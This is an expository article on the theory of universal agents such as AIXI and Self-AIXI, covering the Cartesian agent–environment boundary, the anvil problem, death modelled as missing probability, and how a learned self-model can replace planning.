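# Does learning a self-model make a universal agent embedded in its environment?

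## What AIXI assumes about itself and its environment

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker whose hypotheses cover a very wide class of environments, typically every environment that a computer program could simulate. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI, because it requires more computation than any computer could perform. Theorists study it as an exact description of how an agent would learn and act if computing power were no obstacle.

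AIXI learns to predict what it will observe and chooses its actions, but it does not learn to predict those actions, and nothing in its definition refers to the machine that would have to run it. Real machines are physical objects inside the world they act on. Since 2023, several researchers have designed universal agents that also learn to predict their own actions, and some of these researchers describe their agents as embedded in the environment. Whether that description fits depends on what separates AIXI from its environment, which takes some notation to explain.

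### Histories, policies and environments

In each cycle $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a limb movement as the action and a camera image as the observation, with a reward of +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 at all other times. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ records all actions and percepts before cycle $t$.

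A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each history, the probabilities of the agent's next action. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives, for each history and the action that follows it, the probabilities of the next percept. Both may depend on the whole past, however long. When a policy meets an environment, the two together settle how probable each history is, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write that probability as a product of two parts:

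$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) \;=\; \underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})}_{\text{the agent's part}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{t}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)}_{\text{the environment's part}}$$

The environment's part is usually written $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when the agent supplies the actions $a_{1:t}$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability.

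The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total future reward if that policy acts there, starting from a given history. Some definitions stop the sum at a fixed lifetime $m$, and others run it forever and discount later rewards. For a known environment, the best policy is the one with the highest value.

### AIXI's hypotheses and its planning

AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it averages over candidates. Its forecast is a mixture:

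$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can print ever better underestimates that converge on its true value, though the remaining error may never be known. The class includes every computable environment and programs that stop producing output partway through, for which the probabilities add up to less than one.

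Simpler environments get larger weights $w(\nu)$. In Hutter's version, each environment is a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits and starts with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. This prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s work on sequence prediction. Hutter presents it as a compromise between Epicurus, who would keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Ockham, who would keep the simplest.

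AIXI then chooses the action

$$a_t \;:=\; \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in cycle $t$. Read from the right, the formula takes the total reward of each possible future and weights it by the mixture's probability. It then works backwards, averaging wherever the environment moves and maximising wherever the agent does.

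A toy case shows why the two operations alternate. Suppose there are two levers and only two hypotheses: a 10-bit program in which only the left lever gives a reward of 1, and a 12-bit program in which only the right lever does. These lengths give odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the left lever. If an agent has two pulls and must choose both in advance, it pulls left twice, for an expected reward of 1.6. If it can instead plan to switch levers when the first pull gives no reward, its expected reward is 1.8, because it still gets 1 on the second pull when the right lever is the correct one. AIXI plans in this second way, but over infinitely many hypotheses.

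According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, not in the sense that it earns the highest reward in every environment. No agent can meet a much stronger standard. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes two environments in which the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent failure. The action that leads to reward in one leads to failure in the other, so no single policy can do well in both.

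### Where the agent stands outside

In the product of the agent's part and the environment's part, AIXI is uncertain only about the environment's part, so it uses a mixture over $\nu$ but not over $\pi$. The agent's part comes from the maximisation, which happens after the forecasting.

AIXI never treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in. In the lever example, pulling the left lever leaves the odds at 4 to 1, and only seeing whether it pays out changes them. Hutter's 2003 notation makes this a rule, since actions "are always conditions" and are never assigned probabilities themselves. In his argument that AIXI's forecasts converge on the true ones, Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators".

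For each action, the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to at most one, so with two actions available, the values an ordinary environment assigns to all one-cycle histories can sum to two. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's mixture, read as a function of whole histories, is not a probability distribution over them, or even the looser kind that may sum to less than one. It becomes one only when combined with a policy. In *AIXIjs*, a thesis that implements small versions of these agents, Aslanides (2017) concludes that a model with actions as inputs is implicitly dualistic.

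Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who held that the mind is a different substance from the body. They mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and may learn a great deal about the game, but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Nothing on the screen can rewrite how he thinks. Likewise, AIXI's actions respond to its percepts, but nothing the environment does can change the policy that produces those actions.

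Hutter's papers describe AIXI as an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning only that the agent interacts with it. Later work uses the word more strictly, to mean that the agent is part of the environment and subject to its laws.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

The standard account of the stricter sense is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey that contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, Alexei can hold every possible version of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world, which contains her. She therefore has no function to feed inputs into, and her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else,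 so she can improve herself and other things can damage her.

Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei and AIXI dualistic, and use AIXI as the formal theory of how Alexei works. No comparable theory exists for Emmy. They sort what is missing into four groups of problems, which they regard as aspects of one problem:

- Decision theory: how to choose the best action when the world is not a function of one's action.
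- Embedded world-models: how to model a world too large to fit inside the modeller, with the modeller in it.
- Robust delegation: how to build or become a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how to keep one's own parts from working towards goals of their own.

They object that AIXI defines rationality through an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about, while an embedded agent faces problems that differ in kind from the ones this idealisation solves. They don't object that nobody can run AIXI, since they are happy to reason about idealisations.

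The decision-theory problems bear most directly on self-prediction. The main example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows its own behaviour well enough to be certain that it will not take the ten, then the expected value of taking the ten is conditional on an event of probability zero, and calculating it requires dividing by zero.

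Agents that reason by proof can do worse. Suppose an agent searches for proofs about what each action would yield and acts on what it finds. If it proves "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", it takes the five. The sentence is then true, because the agent never takes the ten, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if they were provable, guarantees that one natural design of this agent will find this proof, given enough time to search.

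Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do removes the division by zero but doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end in disaster because it would be malfunctioning if it did, so it keeps going left for a bad reason. AIXI avoids this problem because it never assigns probabilities to its own actions.

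### Five assumptions in the boundary

The Cartesian boundary, the supposed separation between an agent and its environment, can be divided into the five parts listed below. This division is new here, though it draws on both *Embedded Agency* and Wyeth and Hutter's paper.

1. The agent does not predict its own behaviour. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, does: it trains a network to forecast which moves its own look-ahead search will favour, and uses the forecasts to steer that search.
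2. The agent's action is a free input to its world model, something it can vary in thought while the rest of the world stays put. Two warehouse robots with identical code and identical sensor readings will swerve the same way when they meet, so neither can vary its own move and hold the other's still.
3. The agent's input and output channels are fixed and reliable. A drone with a poor radio link will sometimes carry out a different command from the one its controller sent.
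4. The agent's computation runs outside the environment, which cannot alter it. A robot with a flat battery stops computing.
5. The agent is computationally stronger than anything in its hypotheses. The computer in a self-driving car shares the road with other cars whose computers are as powerful as its own.

AIXI makes all five, though some of them need a qualification.

AIXI assumes that it will keep choosing the best action by the same standard, since each later "max" in its formula represents such a choice. This assumption is stipulated in the formula AIXI computes, so no observation of its past conduct can change it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that people, by contrast, plan their future actions without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

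The assumption about channels is weaker than it looks. A program can ignore some of its inputs, so AIXI's hypotheses already include a world in which one command in ten goes missing. But AIXI cannot represent a change in the interface itself, because the sets of possible actions and percepts are part of its definition. The theory therefore doesn't cover a case where a technician adds a new sensor partway through.

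Hutter's 2003 paper places the agent's computation outside the environment. It models agent and environment as two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes for actions and percepts. Each also has a private work tape, and the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so no event in the environment can flip a bit in the agent's reasoning. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, the ideal policy also maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account, and in Hutter's protocol the environment waits for the next action however long it takes. Hutter recognises that robots are different, remarking that one might work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with too little time to learn how to look after itself. The anvil problem, a well-known objection to AIXI, concerns whether it could ever learn that crushing its own hardware would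 end its reasoning.

The last assumption, that AIXI has more computing power than its environment, follows from the mathematics, because finding the best action against a mixture of lower semicomputable environments is harder than computing any one of them. How much harder depends on the version. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as computable in the limit, by a procedure that may revise its answer many times before it settles. Wyeth and Hutter cite a later result according to which exact AIXI may need more than that. Either way, AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not lower semicomputable, so the first AIXI has no hypothesis that matches it.

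*Embedded Agency* explains that even when no hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture matches the world, the mixture never predicts much worse than any predictor it contains, with the margin set by that predictor's initial weight. The proofs of the existing guarantees about AIXI's actions, however, assume that the true environment has some weight from the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. The best-known way to restore this condition among agents that reason about one another is to use a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

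### Knowing what one does and knowing what one runs on

The later designs add a self-model, which is a probability distribution over the agent's own next action, given the history. The agent now has beliefs about both its own part of the product above and the environment's part. The self-model describes the agent's behaviour, but not its substrate, the physical system that carries out its computation.

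Suppose the same program runs on a laptop and on a server in a data centre. As long as both machines work, they give the same actions for the same histories, so one self-model is right for both. That self-model leaves out the fans, memory chips and power supplies, where the machines differ and where each can fail. Source code lies between behaviour and hardware, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that an AI might know its source code perfectly and still be unable to know its hardware perfectly. In 2012, Hutter suggested that an agent would be self-aware in a technical sense if it had and used a model of itself that included aspects of its own algorithm. He left open whether AIXI meets that standard.

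Learning to predict an agent's behaviour can probably reveal something about its substrate. If a robot's movements become erratic whenever its temperature sensor reads high, a good predictor of its actions will learn the pattern, and with it something about the robot's circuits, without any concept of a circuit. A fault that ends the history is harder to learn about, because no later data record it. How much a predictor can learn indirectly needs to be examined for each design, up to the extreme proposal in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), in which the environment itself computes the agent.

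By definition, a self-model removes the assumption that the agent does not predict its own behaviour. Self-prediction also conflicts with at least two of the other four assumptions. An agent stronger than all its hypotheses has no correct hypothesis about its own actions, so an exactly correct self-model needs either a weaker agent or a richer hypothesis class. An agent that forecasts its action while still treating it as a free choice must specify what happens when the forecast rules that choice out, which is the five-and-ten problem again. Self-prediction does not conflict with the assumptions about the channels and the private work tape, because a distribution over the next action can be perfectly accurate without referring to either.

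## Training AIXI to know its own hardware

Training might teach AIXI about the hardware that a self-model leaves out. AIXI can learn about any computable environment it observes, and a robot can observe its own body, so perhaps AIXI could learn this with the right training, without being redesigned. People have argued about this for more than a decade, mostly over one example.

### The anvil problem

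Suppose a close approximation of AIXI runs on a processor inside a robot, and the robot is holding an anvil above that processor. Dropping the anvil would end the computation. AIXI judges this action by the percepts its hypotheses predict, and none of those hypotheses contains a fact on which AIXI's own choosing depends. Its planning formula assumes that it will keep choosing well whatever happens to the processor. A person would keep the anvil away because the blow would end their thinking. AIXI lacks that reason, but it will still set the anvil aside if its hypotheses predict lower rewards after the fall.

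*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) is the fullest informal treatment. It is a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and "Rob B", who presents the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments along with Bensinger's own. Bensinger argues that AIXI reasons as if it were immortal, cares only about its reward signal, and cannot recognize what it would gain from better hardware. He makes the same criticisms of AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable variant, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, so his objection is not that AIXI is uncomputable. A large enough universe could contain a working AIXI*tl*, which a falling anvil could destroy.

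### The case for training

Xia replies that AIXI already has self-models, which are part of its model of the environment. Engineers could fit the robot with a scanner that reports the state of each of the robot's transistors as a 0 or a 1. If the simplest explanation of these percepts includes a description of the robot's circuits, AIXI will find that description.

The engineers could then stick a magnet to fuse 32, which would slow the robot's right arm until they took the magnet off. They would let AIXI loose only after many harmless changes like this had taught it which physical events go with which changes in its behaviour. They could also teach it caution by lowering its reward a little whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a volcano. They wouldn't have to cover every danger, because AIXI is best at generalising. If its reward has fallen as each of eight deadly things came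 near, it should predict the same for a ninth.

Several commenters on Bensinger's post strengthened this case. Cyan, a Bayesian statistician, pointed out that if naturalized induction (inductive reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner as a physical process) can run as a computer program, then AIXI's hypotheses already include it. A program can simulate a whole physical world, including the robot, and print the contents of the register that holds the robot's sensor data.

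V_V described a program that goes further. It accepts one more action from AIXI, ignores every action after that, and hands control to a subroutine called AGENT inside the simulated world. If AIXI's last effective action drops an anvil on AGENT, the program predicts lower rewards. V_V conceded that no program in the class can contain AIXI itself, so AGENT would have to be a mixture of computable approximations to it.

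Another commenter, dankane, imagined AIXI discovering a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's actions. AIXI could alter BRAIN slightly at a moment when nothing depends on it, see the effect, and conclude that it affects the world only through BRAIN. It would then have reason to protect BRAIN, and perhaps to upgrade it.

Hutter seems to hold a similar view. In a much later comment on the post, Cole Wyeth summarised conversations in which Hutter said that the anvil problem would not matter in practice. An agent would form a self-model by watching itself through its own camera, as a person writing sees their hand move the pen. Wyeth's summary includes one exception, the part of the hardware that produces and stores the action bits.

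### Cliffs, buttons and simplicity

Some of Bensinger's replies concern the rewards. If programmers lower the reward by pressing a button, AIXI learns what the programmers consider dangerous, so it predicts no penalty from a threat they would overlook and doesn't avoid it. Small, temporary penalties near a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and a good Bayesian agent may think that possibility worth testing. AIXI may also notice that penalties come only when someone's hand is near the button, and approach the edge when nobody is there. The programmers can't solve this by keeping the robot away from cliffs if its job is to rescue climbers.

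These replies are weaker against training in which the damage itself reduces reward. Suppose a robot earns reward by carrying parts and drops them whenever the magnet slows its arm. It then loses reward even if no programmer notices the damage.

Bensinger's other reply is that a program that can stop is longer than one that cannot, so the simplest program that fits AIXI's history will always predict more percepts. He adds that someone who keeps getting burned and cut in implausible ways while making toast would still not conclude that the universe will cease to exist if they try again. Xia objects that a predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will readily predict 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger answers that the history of a robot walking towards a cliff looks nothing like a countdown, and that every run of zeros in this history has so far ended.

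Cyan disagreed about which program is longer. In Cyan's view, a program that simulates the robot's world but keeps supplying lively percepts after the processor is gone needs extra code to make an exception for one piece of matter. The commenter itaibn0 replied that every hypothesis AIXI takes seriously must single out that piece of matter anyway, since AIXI's percepts come from it and its actions go into it. Cyan accepted this but held that AIXI can learn this connection from experience, whereas the exception is false.

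Cyan's argument about rewards is stronger than Bensinger's. Suppose a program simulates a workshop and, in every cycle, prints the contents of one register in the robot. After the simulated anvil crushes the register, the program keeps printing whatever a crushed register reads, and any program that predicts an afterlife needs more code. Bensinger's argument from length applies to programs with a special instruction for halting, which this one doesn't need.

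However, the reading from a crushed register depends on the wiring. If a dead line counts as a reward of 0, the program predicts zeros and AIXI has a reason to avoid the anvil. If the register sticks at its last value and that value was 1, the same program predicts a reward of 1 in every future cycle, which gives AIXI a reason to seek the anvil.

### When the damage is to the choosing

Even when the program predicts zeros, it describes a world in which cycles continue and AIXI goes on sending commands that have no effect. In reality, both the cycles and the commands would stop.

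This mistake makes no difference in the case of the falling anvil. If every sequence of later actions earns zero, the best one also earns zero, which is what AIXI would get if it could no longer choose. Bensinger agreed that AIXI might discover BRAIN, but said that AIXI would treat it as a tool and so take less care of it than of something it considered itself. In reply, dankane pointed out that AIXI would expect its actions to no longer affect its percepts if BRAIN broke, which seems reason enough to be careful. Tyrrell_McAllister made a similar argument about the robot's whole body.

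The mistake matters when damage changes AIXI's choices without ending them. The magnet on fuse 32 only slows an arm. AIXI issues a command, the command enters its history, and the camera shows the arm lagging. The magnet affects only what happens after the command, which is what AIXI predicts.

Now suppose the engineers put the magnet on the chip that compares the available actions, so that the robot pulls the left lever whenever it calculates that the right lever is better. The history records "left" and the camera shows the arm going left, so nothing looks wrong. AIXI learns nothing from the recorded action itself, because it never treats its own actions as evidence.

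Suppose further that the right lever gives a reward of 1, the left lever gives 0, ten pulls remain, and the robot can earn an immediate 0.5 by letting the engineers attach this magnet. If it refuses, it earns 10. If it accepts, it pulls the wrong lever ten times and ends up with 0.5. But AIXI accepts, because its formula values accepting at 10.5, on the assumption that it will pull the right lever every time. Repeating the lesson does not help, because each time the history shows what AIXI already knew, that the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 1. Bensinger gives the general reason in his answer to the transistor scanner. However well AIXI predicts a sensor pointed at its memory, it still predicts that its future actions will follow from correct updating on that memory.

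V_V's program is the best candidate for a hypothesis that gets this case right, since it hands control to a simulated machine that the magnet can corrupt. But until the handover, it makes the same predictions as an ordinary program that never hands over control, so no training can raise its weight relative to that program. It also starts with less weight, because the handover takes extra code. If the handover time passes while AIXI is working normally, V_V's program has to calculate AIXI's actions, while the ordinary program receives them as inputs.

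Bensinger made a similar point to Cyan, saying that AIXI can consider every hypothesis about what the physical world is like, but not every hypothesis about which thing in that world it is. Programs that reason well about AIXI's hardware do exist in its class, but he doubted that they would start with reasonable weights. He proposed giving the agent explicit bridge hypotheses, which link its computation to physical states.

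The training defence therefore works for the arm and the camera, and probably for an anvil that would disable both. It fails for the hardware that produces the actions, which is the exception in Wyeth's summary.

### Death as missing probability

Late in the dialogue, Xia proposes adding halting programs to AIXI's hypotheses, so that the end of the output can represent death. Wyeth notes in another comment that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some of its programs loop forever without printing another percept. Nobody can remove these programs in advance, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will stop printing percepts.

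These programs leave AIXI's probabilities for the next percept short of one, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

$$L_\xi(h_{<t}a_t) \;=\; 1-\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

On this reading, if the possible percepts have a total probability of 0.97, the estimated chance of death in this cycle is 0.03. The reading has some appeal because a policy chooses an action only when it has a history that ends in a percept, so if the percept never comes, the agent never acts again. Unlike the program with the crushed register, a hypothesis that stops supplying percepts does represent the end of AIXI's choosing. But it attributes that end to the environment's program, and it need not contain a processor. Bensinger had already told Cyan that a halting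 program predicts the end of everything, not a world that carries on without AIXI.

Under this definition, death has a fixed value of 0, because the expected reward is a sum over percepts weighted by their probabilities, and missing probability adds nothing to the sum. Martin and colleagues prove that dying in this sense is worth exactly as much as entering a state in which a special "death percept" repeats forever with a reward of 0. They replace any environment that may stop producing percepts with one that never does, assign the missing probability to the death percept, and show that every policy keeps the same value. The zero follows from using probabilities that can sum to less than one, so no designer has to choose it.

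The consequences depend on the range of the rewards. Suppose a robot has three cycles left and can either keep working for a reward of 0.6 per cycle or drop the anvil and certainly receive no further percepts. Subtracting 1 from every reward shifts the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. In most theories of reinforcement learning, this would not change the robot's choice, because it lowers the value of every option equally.

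| Range of rewards | Keep working | Drop the anvil: death as missing probability | Drop the anvil: death as an ordinary percept with the lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2 | 0 | 3 × (−1) = −3 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the robot keeps working. With rewards between −1 and 0, it drops the anvil if death is modeled as missing probability, because dying has a value of 0 and continuing to work has a value of −1.2. If death were an ordinary percept, its reward would have shifted with the others, and the robot would have kept working in both cases.

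Martin and colleagues prove the general result for AIμ, an agent given the true model of its environment from the start. If rewards are never negative and at least one action has positive value, AIμ avoids any action that brings certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. They suggest designers might exploit this by building an agent that destroys itself once it becomes competent enough to do so, but they admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

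### Learning from survival

AIμ knows how dangerous the anvil is. AIXI has to find out, and its own death can never be part of its data.

Suppose that in the magnet tests AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one in which each test has a 10% chance of ending its history and one in which the tests are safe. Its initial estimate of the risk of the next test is then 5%. Each test it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After ten tests, its estimate is 2.6%, and after fifty it is about one in 2,000, even if the true risk is 10%. At that risk, only about one robot in 200 would survive fifty tests, but any that did would be almost certain that magnets are harmless, because the evidence that could have corrected it occurs only in histories that ended.

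Martin and colleagues prove this for risky environments in general. Every environment that may stop producing percepts has a safe version, in which the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. As long as AIXI survives, the weight of the true, risky environment relative to its safe version never rises, and it falls each time AIXI survives a real risk of death. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it takes goes to zero.

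AIXI's estimate of its risk of death can stay high for actions it doesn't take. In their example, one action is always safe, and the other is to jump off a cliff and die. Because AIXI never jumps, the risky and safe versions of the environment predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change, and AIXI can go on assigning the jump a high probability of death forever. AIXI becomes sure of its safety by taking risks and surviving them, which may be exactly what happens during a course of survivable hardware changes.

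A robot can get some of the missing evidence from other machines. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, matheist imagined several AIXI*tl* robots in a room with mirrors and with cables that let each one read the others' percepts. When an anvil falls on one robot, the rest read garbage from its cable, and each might infer that an anvil would do the same to its own percepts. Another commenter, cromulented, had already objected to a simpler version without the cables, because the observer still receives input after its twin is destroyed, and the destruction is just one more percept. That is true, but the inference requires only a simple physics that treats all the robots alike. A robot would then learn to expect garbage after an anvil falls on it, which may be enough to make it careful, but it would not learn to expect that it will stop choosing.

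### Missing probability as ignorance

Hutter has since helped develop a different interpretation of the missing probability. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death. It may only mean that some of the agent's predictors have stopped making predictions. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every probability distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations, and values a policy by the worst of them. This value is calculated with the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to cases where probabilities sum to less than one.

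When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, and the new value equals the old one. In other cases the two values can differ. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability is treated as death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

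If the missing probability represents ignorance, the agent assumes it will keep receiving the lowest available reward, which is 1 in this environment because there is no reward of 0. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

The same change removes the oddity in the anvil example. When the rewards shift down by 1, the worst continuation also shifts down, from 0 to −1 per cycle, so dropping the anvil is worth −3 and the robot keeps working whichever reward range its designers chose. It keeps working because it assumes the worst about percepts it cannot predict, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their account does not justify this pessimism. As an alternative, they mention looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities. The usual method, due to Solomonoff, roughly speaking ignores the programs that have stopped producing output and rescales the probabilities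 of the rest to sum to one. An agent that planned this way would evaluate dropping the anvil using only the hypotheses in which percepts continue after it lands.

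## Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions with a separate self-model

After the engineers put their magnet on the chip that compares AIXI's actions, every wrong pull of the lever goes into the history, but AIXI learns nothing from those entries. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a universal agent, Self-AIXI, that learns from such entries. It has a second set of hypotheses, about its own policy, and updates their weights each time it acts.

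### Learning in place of planning

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace planning with learning, not to put an agent inside its environment. AIXI plans its whole future before every action and starts again from scratch when the next percept arrives. AlphaZero wastes less work because its network keeps what earlier searches found, a technique called distillation. Distillation works well in practice, but Catt and colleagues saw little theory about when it leads to optimal behaviour. Self-AIXI is an extreme case, in which the agent predicts its later actions instead of searching over them.

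They suggest that a strong sequence predictor, such as a large language model, could serve as the self-model in a practical version. They also expect a separate self-model to be easier for people to check than an agent whose parts are mixed together, at least if the self-model is a proper Bayesian mixture.

Their paper does not claim that Self-AIXI is embedded. It credits other researchers, including Orseau and Ring, with going further by placing the agent inside its own environment. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) thinks Self-AIXI makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency and describes it as a theoretical model of distillation.

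### Two mixtures and one maximisation

Self-AIXI's self-model is a mixture over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate policies:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$$

Here $\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})$ is the weight of policy $\pi$ after the history so far. When the agent acts, each policy's weight changes according to how well that policy predicted the action:

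$$\omega(\pi\mid h_{1:t})=\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})}$$

A policy that gave the action twice the probability that the whole mixture gave it doubles its weight. The agent's beliefs about the environment work in the same way, with percepts in place of actions:

$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\nu\mid h_{1:t})=w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

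This is AIXI's mixture $\xi$, written one cycle at a time. Actions change only the weights $\omega$, and percepts change only the weights $w$.

To choose an action, Self-AIXI works out what each available action is worth if the self-model governs every later step:

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\Big(r_t+\gamma\sum_{a_{t+1}}\zeta(a_{t+1}\mid h_{1:t})\;Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{1:t},a_{t+1})\Big)$$

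The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}):=\arg\max_{a_t}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a_t)$$

Replacing the inner sum over $a_{t+1}$ with a maximum would turn this agent back into AIXI, which maximises at every future step. Self-AIXI maximises only over its present action and averages over its later actions, using its self-model's probabilities for them.

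Like AIXI, Self-AIXI has to forecast the future and can't be computed exactly over the classes that make an agent universal. Its advantage is that it forecasts what will happen if it keeps behaving as it does. Catt and colleagues note that an agent can usually estimate this from experience more easily than what would happen if it behaved perfectly.

A small example shows how learning can substitute for planning. Each morning a robot can choose to enter a room with two levers, and it knows that the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0. Its self-model contains two equally weighted policies, one that always pulls the left lever and one that flips a coin. Before the first morning, the self-model assigns the left lever a probability of 0.75, so the robot expects a reward of 0.75 from entering the room. AIXI would expect 1. Once inside, the robot compares the levers and pulls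 the left one, which is evidence for the first policy. The odds in favour of that policy are 2 to 1 after one morning and 32 to 1 after five, when the expected reward from entering has risen to about 0.985.

The best available action is worth at least as much as the average action under the self-model, so each choice is at least as good as the self-model predicted, and usually a little better. The self-model then learns to predict the improvement, which raises the value of the situations that lead up to it.

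Catt and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They started with a computable approximation to AIXI that estimates the value of an action by simulating futures with random moves, then built a version that chose those moves with a learned self-model. They ran each agent once for 10,000 steps on each of five small problems, with 500 simulated futures per decision. The agent with the self-model finished with clearly higher rewards on three problems, including a maze where it averaged 1.08 per step and the other agent averaged −1.0. The two did about equally well on simplified poker and on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. With only one run per problem, the results are weak evidence that self-prediction can usefully guide planning. The experiment does not test whether self-prediction can replace planning altogether, because both agents still search.

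### A route that depends on acting correctly

Self-prediction also helps when an agent does not always do what it chose to do, a benefit the paper does not discuss. Wyeth describes a robot, suggested by Samuel Alexander, that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. High radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's processor and makes it misbehave. Because "deliberation crowds out prediction", as Wyeth puts it, an AIXI robot would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

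Suppose this robot can take two routes. Route A leads through a radioactive room, where the robot gets a reward of 1 if its next action is correct and 0 otherwise. Route B avoids the room and gives a guaranteed reward of 0.7. On past visits to the room, the robot has acted correctly half the time.

AIXI values route A by assuming that it will take the best action there. That action gives a reward of 1, which is more than the 0.7 from route B, so AIXI takes route A. A Self-AIXI robot whose self-model gives the correct action a probability of 0.5 values route A at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it takes route B. Over a hundred trips, AIXI gets a total reward of about 50 and Self-AIXI gets 70.

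The self-model can predict errors in the room without predicting them elsewhere, because a policy can depend on anything in the history. One candidate policy acts correctly unless the radiation meter reads high, and then acts at random. The same reasoning applies to the magnet on the comparison chip, which AIXI accepted. If reversible tests had taught a Self-AIXI robot to expect wrong pulls whenever its camera shows the magnet in place, it would value accepting the magnet at 0.5 and refusing it at 10, so it would refuse.

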